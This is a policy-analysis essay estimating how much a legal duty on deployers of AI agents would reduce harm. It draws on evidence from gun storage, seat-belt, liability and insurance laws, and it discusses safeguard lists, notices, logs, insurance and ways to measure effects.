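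Gun storage offers a rough check. In states with a child access prevention (CAP) law, 36.7% of owners knew about it (see the section on gun owners' awareness). The check assumes that 20% of those who knew locked up their guns because of the law, and that locks prevent 70% of the harm, close to the 73% in the main study of gun storage (see the section on whether deployers can prevent the harm). It also assumes that the law covers every owner and that no harm moves elsewhere.

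0.367 × 0.20 × 0.70 ≈ 0.051

The law would then prevent about 5% of the harm from unsecured guns, close to the 5% to 8% reduction in adolescent gun suicide that MacAllister and colleagues estimated after correcting for bias. For the effect to reach the original estimate of 13%, about half of the owners who knew about the law would have had to change their habits because of it.

The match is only rough, because the 20% is a guess and the corrected estimates cover all adolescent gun suicides, including those with guns that were locked up. A simulation in *Association of Increased Safe Household Firearm Storage With Firearm Suicide* avoids the second problem. It estimated that youth deaths from gun suicides and accidents would fall by about 10% if an intervention had a 20% chance of persuading each owner who lived with children to lock up every gun. If only the 36.7% who know about a law can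 respond to it, the fall is a little under 4%. Some of those owners were probably guessing, which would reduce the fall to about 2%. The formula therefore gives roughly 2% to 5% for guns, at or below the lower of the two corrected estimates.

### Two cases for agents

Every number for agents in this table is an assumption. The last column gives the nearest evidence and the section that reports it.

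| Share | Little-known law | Well-publicised, enforced law | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | 0.6 | 0.6 | Employers who decided New York's hiring law didn't apply to them ("Would careless deployers be caught and made to pay?") |
| Deployers aware | 0.3 | 0.8 | Owners' knowledge of storage laws ("Did gun owners know about the laws and lock up their guns?") |
| Aware deployers who add safeguards | 0.2 | 0.4 | Bars' response to police checks ("Would careless deployers be caught and made to pay?") |
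| Harm the safeguards stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tests of limits on agents' tools ("Can deployers prevent the harm, or is it up to developers?") |
| Harm not displaced | 0.8 | 0.8 | Staff who use unapproved agents ("Would the harm move elsewhere?") |
| **Harm reduced** | **1.4%** | **7.7%** | |

The stronger law prevents about five times as much harm because higher awareness multiplies the effect by 2.7 and wider adoption doubles it. The safeguards are no more effective than under the weaker law.

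Raising any input by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so the inputs with the most room to rise matter most. For the little-known law, perfect adoption alone would raise the reduction from 1.4% to 7.2%. Perfect awareness alone would raise it to 4.8%, perfect safeguards to 2.9%, and perfect coverage to 2.4%, while ending displacement would raise it to 1.8%. For the well-publicised law, adoption still has the most room to rise, but safeguards come next. Perfect safeguards could raise the reduction from 7.7% to 15.4%, whereas telling the remaining deployers about the law would raise it only to 9.6%. A government should therefore spend on publicity early and on better safeguards later.

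Even if every covered deployer knew about the law and obeyed it, harm would fall by at most 24% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). Under these assumptions, no duty on deployers alone could prevent the other 76%.

### What multiplication leaves out

The formula treats the five shares as independent, and they probably aren't. For example, the deployers under the little-known law might fall into two groups that cause equal harm. In the careful group, 50% know about the law and 35% of those add a safeguard, but the safeguard stops only 20% of their remaining harm because they were already well protected. In the careless group, 10% know about the law and 5% of those add a safeguard, which would stop 80% of their harm. The averages are the same as before (0.3, 0.2 and 0.5), but the reduction falls from 1.4% to 0.9%, because the deployers who add safeguards are mostly those with the least harm left to prevent.

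Something similar may have happened with seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts reduced traffic deaths by significantly less than the US road safety agency assumed. They found little sign that belted drivers took more risks. More likely, careful drivers were the first to buckle up. Multiplying the number of new belt wearers by the agency's estimate would therefore have predicted too many lives saved.

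Rare disasters can also account for most of the total harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of business deployments rely on models from three companies. One faulty model could therefore cause losses at thousands of firms at once. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against such losses.

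If ordinary agent accidents cost $50 million a year and a $20 billion disaster happened one year in a hundred, disasters would account for $200 million of the $250 million average yearly harm. A law that cut ordinary accidents by 7.7% but did nothing about disasters would reduce average harm by only 1.5%, although the reduction would appear to be 7.7% in years without a disaster. Preventing a tenth of the disasters would save an average of $20 million a year, about five times the saving from ordinary accidents. Narrow permissions could achieve some of that reduction, because they limit the damage whichever model fails.

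Changes in norms would increase the law's effect. Deployers may copy a customer's or competitor's practices without hearing of the statute, and such habits take time to spread. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) studied primary seat-belt laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Deaths among vehicle occupants were about 4.5% lower in the year a law began, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 8% lower after four or more years. Some of that growth may have appeared only because some laws began partway through a year. Still, a formula that counts only people who know about a law will probably understate its effect after a decade.

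### When should the duty apply?

Lawmakers have several ways to raise the inputs, and each depends on somebody doing extra work.

| Design choice | Input it would mainly raise | Who has to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Duty that applies from unsafe deployment, not from harm | Adoption | Regulators, who must look for breaches |
| Listed safeguards instead of reasonable care | Adoption and harm stopped | Whoever keeps the list current |
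| Notice at installation | Awareness | Developers |
| Protection from liability for compliant deployers | Adoption | Courts, which must check compliance |
| Required logs | Adoption, through easier claims | Deployers |
| Compulsory insurance | Awareness and adoption | Insurers, who must check safeguards |

Seat-belt laws give some evidence on whether it matters when a duty can be enforced. Under a primary law, police can stop a driver for not wearing a belt. Under a secondary law, they can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason, so going unbelted is seldom punished. A duty on deployers that could be enforced only after harm would have much the same weakness. Anderson, Liang and Sabia estimate that primary laws cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Secondary laws seemed to cut them by about 4% in an older kind of model, but the effect nearly disappeared in a newer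 one. However, states that upgraded from a secondary to a primary law saw no clear further fall in the main models, as they should have if the power to stop drivers made the difference. The states that began with a primary law may have differed in other ways.

Financial regulators already enforce duties that apply before harm occurs. Blycha and colleagues note that Australia's cases against Westpac, a bank, and Crown, a casino company, treated the lack of adequate automated monitoring as a breach in itself. Regulators could act without waiting for a victim to prove a loss.

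The best argument against an early trigger is that it penalises deployers who have hurt nobody, and would probably penalise the wrong ones. An agency with few staff will pursue registered companies with incomplete paperwork, because they are easy to find, and miss a hobbyist with an exposed agent. Waiting for harm avoids this unfairness but does little to deter accidents too big for a company to pay for, a point Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes about AI developers. An early trigger still seems better for agents, as long as the regulator checks something it can observe, such as exposed agents or permission settings.

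### A list of safeguards or reasonable care?

A duty of reasonable care can adapt to any agent, but a small firm can't easily tell what the duty requires, and courts may struggle too. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) calls the lack of clear AI standards a major barrier to judging fault.

A list removes the guesswork, but nobody has good evidence about what should be on it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how insurers required firewalls, encryption and similar controls for years without knowing which ones worked best. They expect more uncertainty with AI, and warn that companies may adopt symbolic safeguards that reduce their legal risk but not the danger. A short list is safer in this respect, because keeping a backup out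 of the agent's reach and withholding powers it doesn't need would limit damage however the model behaves.

Somebody would also have to update the list, and a private certifier could do it. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was then starting fires. According to Trout and colleagues, the laboratory's mark became a condition of getting insurance, and lawmakers later wrote it into law. But Haykel, examining a California bill that would let private bodies certify AI developers, warns that these bodies might compete by being lenient because they would need clients to survive.

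A detailed list could also weaken the pressure on developers. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, DC, a person who is even 1% at fault for their own loss generally can't recover anything in a negligence suit. If a deployer there skipped a listed backup, a developer whose product caused nearly all of the damage could use that lapse to avoid paying. In 33 states the deployer would lose its claim only if it was about half or more at fault. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by stating that a breach of the duty doesn't bar the deployer's own claims.

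### Notice, protection and logs

People who already own guns may never hear about a storage law passed years later. Software can show a notice every time someone installs an agent, connects it to a database or switches off a safeguard. If everyone saw the notice but only half of those who didn't already know about the law took it in, awareness would rise from 0.3 to 0.65. The little-known law would then prevent 3.1% of the harm instead of 1.4%, a gain few other measures would match for so little money.

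People might click through a notice, as they do with approval requests. They would be more likely to read it if it appeared rarely, such as only when they loosened a setting. Even then, they might not comply, because they could know about the duty without expecting a penalty. Developers would also have to build the notice in, and anyone assembling an agent from an open-weight model might never see it.

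A custodial duty could reward deployers who comply by protecting them from liability. Ohio did this for data security in 2018, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. A company there can defend itself against a data breach lawsuit by showing that its security programme followed a recognised standard, and several other states have passed similar laws. For a custodial duty, the listed safeguards could serve as the standard.

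However, people may take less care when they can't be sued. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, a period in which 16 adopted no-fault laws that limited lawsuits between drivers. They estimated that the limits raised traffic deaths by about 6%. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the same study, puts the rise at 10%.

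Legal protection could also make agent deployers less careful, which could cancel the benefit. Suppose protection doubled adoption under the little-known law, raising the reduction in harm to 2.9%. If protected deployers caused half of all the harm and became 6% more dangerous, they would add 3% to the total and offset that reduction. The comparison with no-fault laws is pessimistic, because those laws protected careless drivers too, whereas a deployer would have to earn its protection. But a firm that has done everything on the list still has less reason to fix a danger the list doesn't mention. Haykel suggests two narrower forms of protection for developers that would also suit deployers. One caps damages instead of removing them, and the other blocks claims only by the people and businesses that chose to use the agent, so bystanders can still sue.

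Logs make penalties more likely by making claims easier to prove. Courts could presume that a deployer is at fault if it can't produce its logs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive already has a similar rule, under which a court presumes that a product was defective if its producer withholds technical evidence the court ordered it to disclose (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

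A log doesn't prevent accidents, and the threat of a lawsuit can make records less useful. Schwarcz and Wolff found that after computer break-ins, the lawyers overseeing the investigation sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were missing. This threat would affect a required log of the agent's actions less than an investigator's report, since software writes the log before anyone knows there will be a lawsuit. Complete logs also copy customers' data into a second place that thieves can attack, so the law should limit what they contain and how long deployers keep them.

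### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would help victims of firms that can't pay, and an insurer could inform its customers about the duty and check their safeguards. Medicine offers a good precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists pooled claims records to find out what was killing patients. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say that many people credit the project with much of the fall. Monitoring equipment also improved in those years, so the project doesn't explain the whole fall.

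Evidence from car insurance suggests the opposite. Cohen and Dehejia found that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Compulsory insurance reduced that share by 2.4 points, which implies nearly 5% more deaths. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, likewise found higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. A 5% rise in agent harm would cancel the benefit of the little-known law and most of the benefit of the stronger one.

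Insured drivers apparently took less care even though a crash could kill them. Deployers don't risk their lives, which suggests that moral hazard could be worse among them. But insurers could limit it by checking an agent's permissions and logs, whereas in the years of the study they couldn't see how their customers drove.

Insurers' record in computer security is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff, however, say most cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires and set prices by a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often pays no less. Insurers may also not know much about agents yet. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed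 AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported a mature way of governing agents.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. For the most advanced AI, he favours requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes over a broad mandate for routine risks, even though his employer sells insurance for agents and would presumably gain from a broad mandate. Yao adds that insurance encourages carelessness unless liability depends on verified limits on the agent. Making every deployer buy insurance therefore looks like the weakest of the six choices, at least until insurers routinely check safeguards. Requiring it only for agents that can move other people's money would be easier to defend.

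### How to measure the effect

Researchers still argue about gun storage laws partly because nobody recorded how people stored their guns before the laws passed. For AI agents, the most important step is to start measuring deployers' safeguards now. Developers already hold much of the data, such as the share of users in each state who switch off permission checks. A yearly survey of the same few thousand deployers could cover backups, logs and approval rules. Researchers should also record whether deployers know about the law, since Rowhani-Rahbar and colleagues note that few gun studies have tested the steps between a law and its effect.

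If states then adopted a custodial duty in different years, researchers could run a difference-in-differences study like those of youth gun deaths. They would need a modern version of the method, because the older one includes early adopters in the comparison group for later ones, which biases the result if the law's effect grows over time. The estimated effect of secondary seat-belt laws shrank when researchers corrected for this.

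Counting accidents would be harder. Trout and colleagues estimate that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, though they say the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Raw counts would rise almost everywhere, so a study would have to measure incidents per unit of use. Reporting rules would also have to start in every state before the duty did. Otherwise, a law that made deployers report accidents would seem to cause them. Haykel recommends a federal reporting programme, which would solve this problem.

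Even good data might not reveal a small effect. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two groups of equal size, a study needs roughly this many incidents in each:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln of the rate ratio)²

Detecting a 7.7% reduction would take about 2,500 incidents per group, and detecting a 1.4% reduction about 75,000. Comparing changes over time instead of a single period roughly doubles both numbers, and they rise further if accidents cluster in certain states or months. No public collection of agent accidents comes close to the larger number, so a study could not distinguish a law with a small benefit from one with none.

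Safeguards are much easier to study. If 20% of unprotected deployers would add a backup within a year anyway, and the little-known law raised this to 26%, a study could detect the difference with about 770 unprotected deployers in each group, before allowing for clustering. Near misses, such as blocked attempts to delete a database, would also help because they are more common than disasters. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) addresses the related problem of using an agent's observable behaviour and the customers exposed to it to estimate an insurer's losses.

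Researchers could also adapt the negative-control check that MacAllister and colleagues want gun researchers to use routinely. Data losses from employees' manual deletions could serve as the control, because a duty on agents should hardly affect them. If deployers abandon agents, staff might take over the work and make more mistakes, so researchers should count these losses per task.

A large developer could respond to one state's law by making its settings safer for all its customers. Deployers in other states would then improve too, so a comparison between states would show little difference even though the law had its widest effect. Researchers could look for a sudden change in settings everywhere, but they couldn't easily prove that the law caused it.

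Researchers could test some of the links without a law. A developer could show a notice about safeguards to a random half of new users and compare the two groups' settings a month later. A regulator that scans for exposed agents could send warnings to a random half of the owners it can reach, then scan again. Together, these experiments would replace two of the biggest guesses in the formula, the shares for awareness and adoption, with data, though neither would measure harm.
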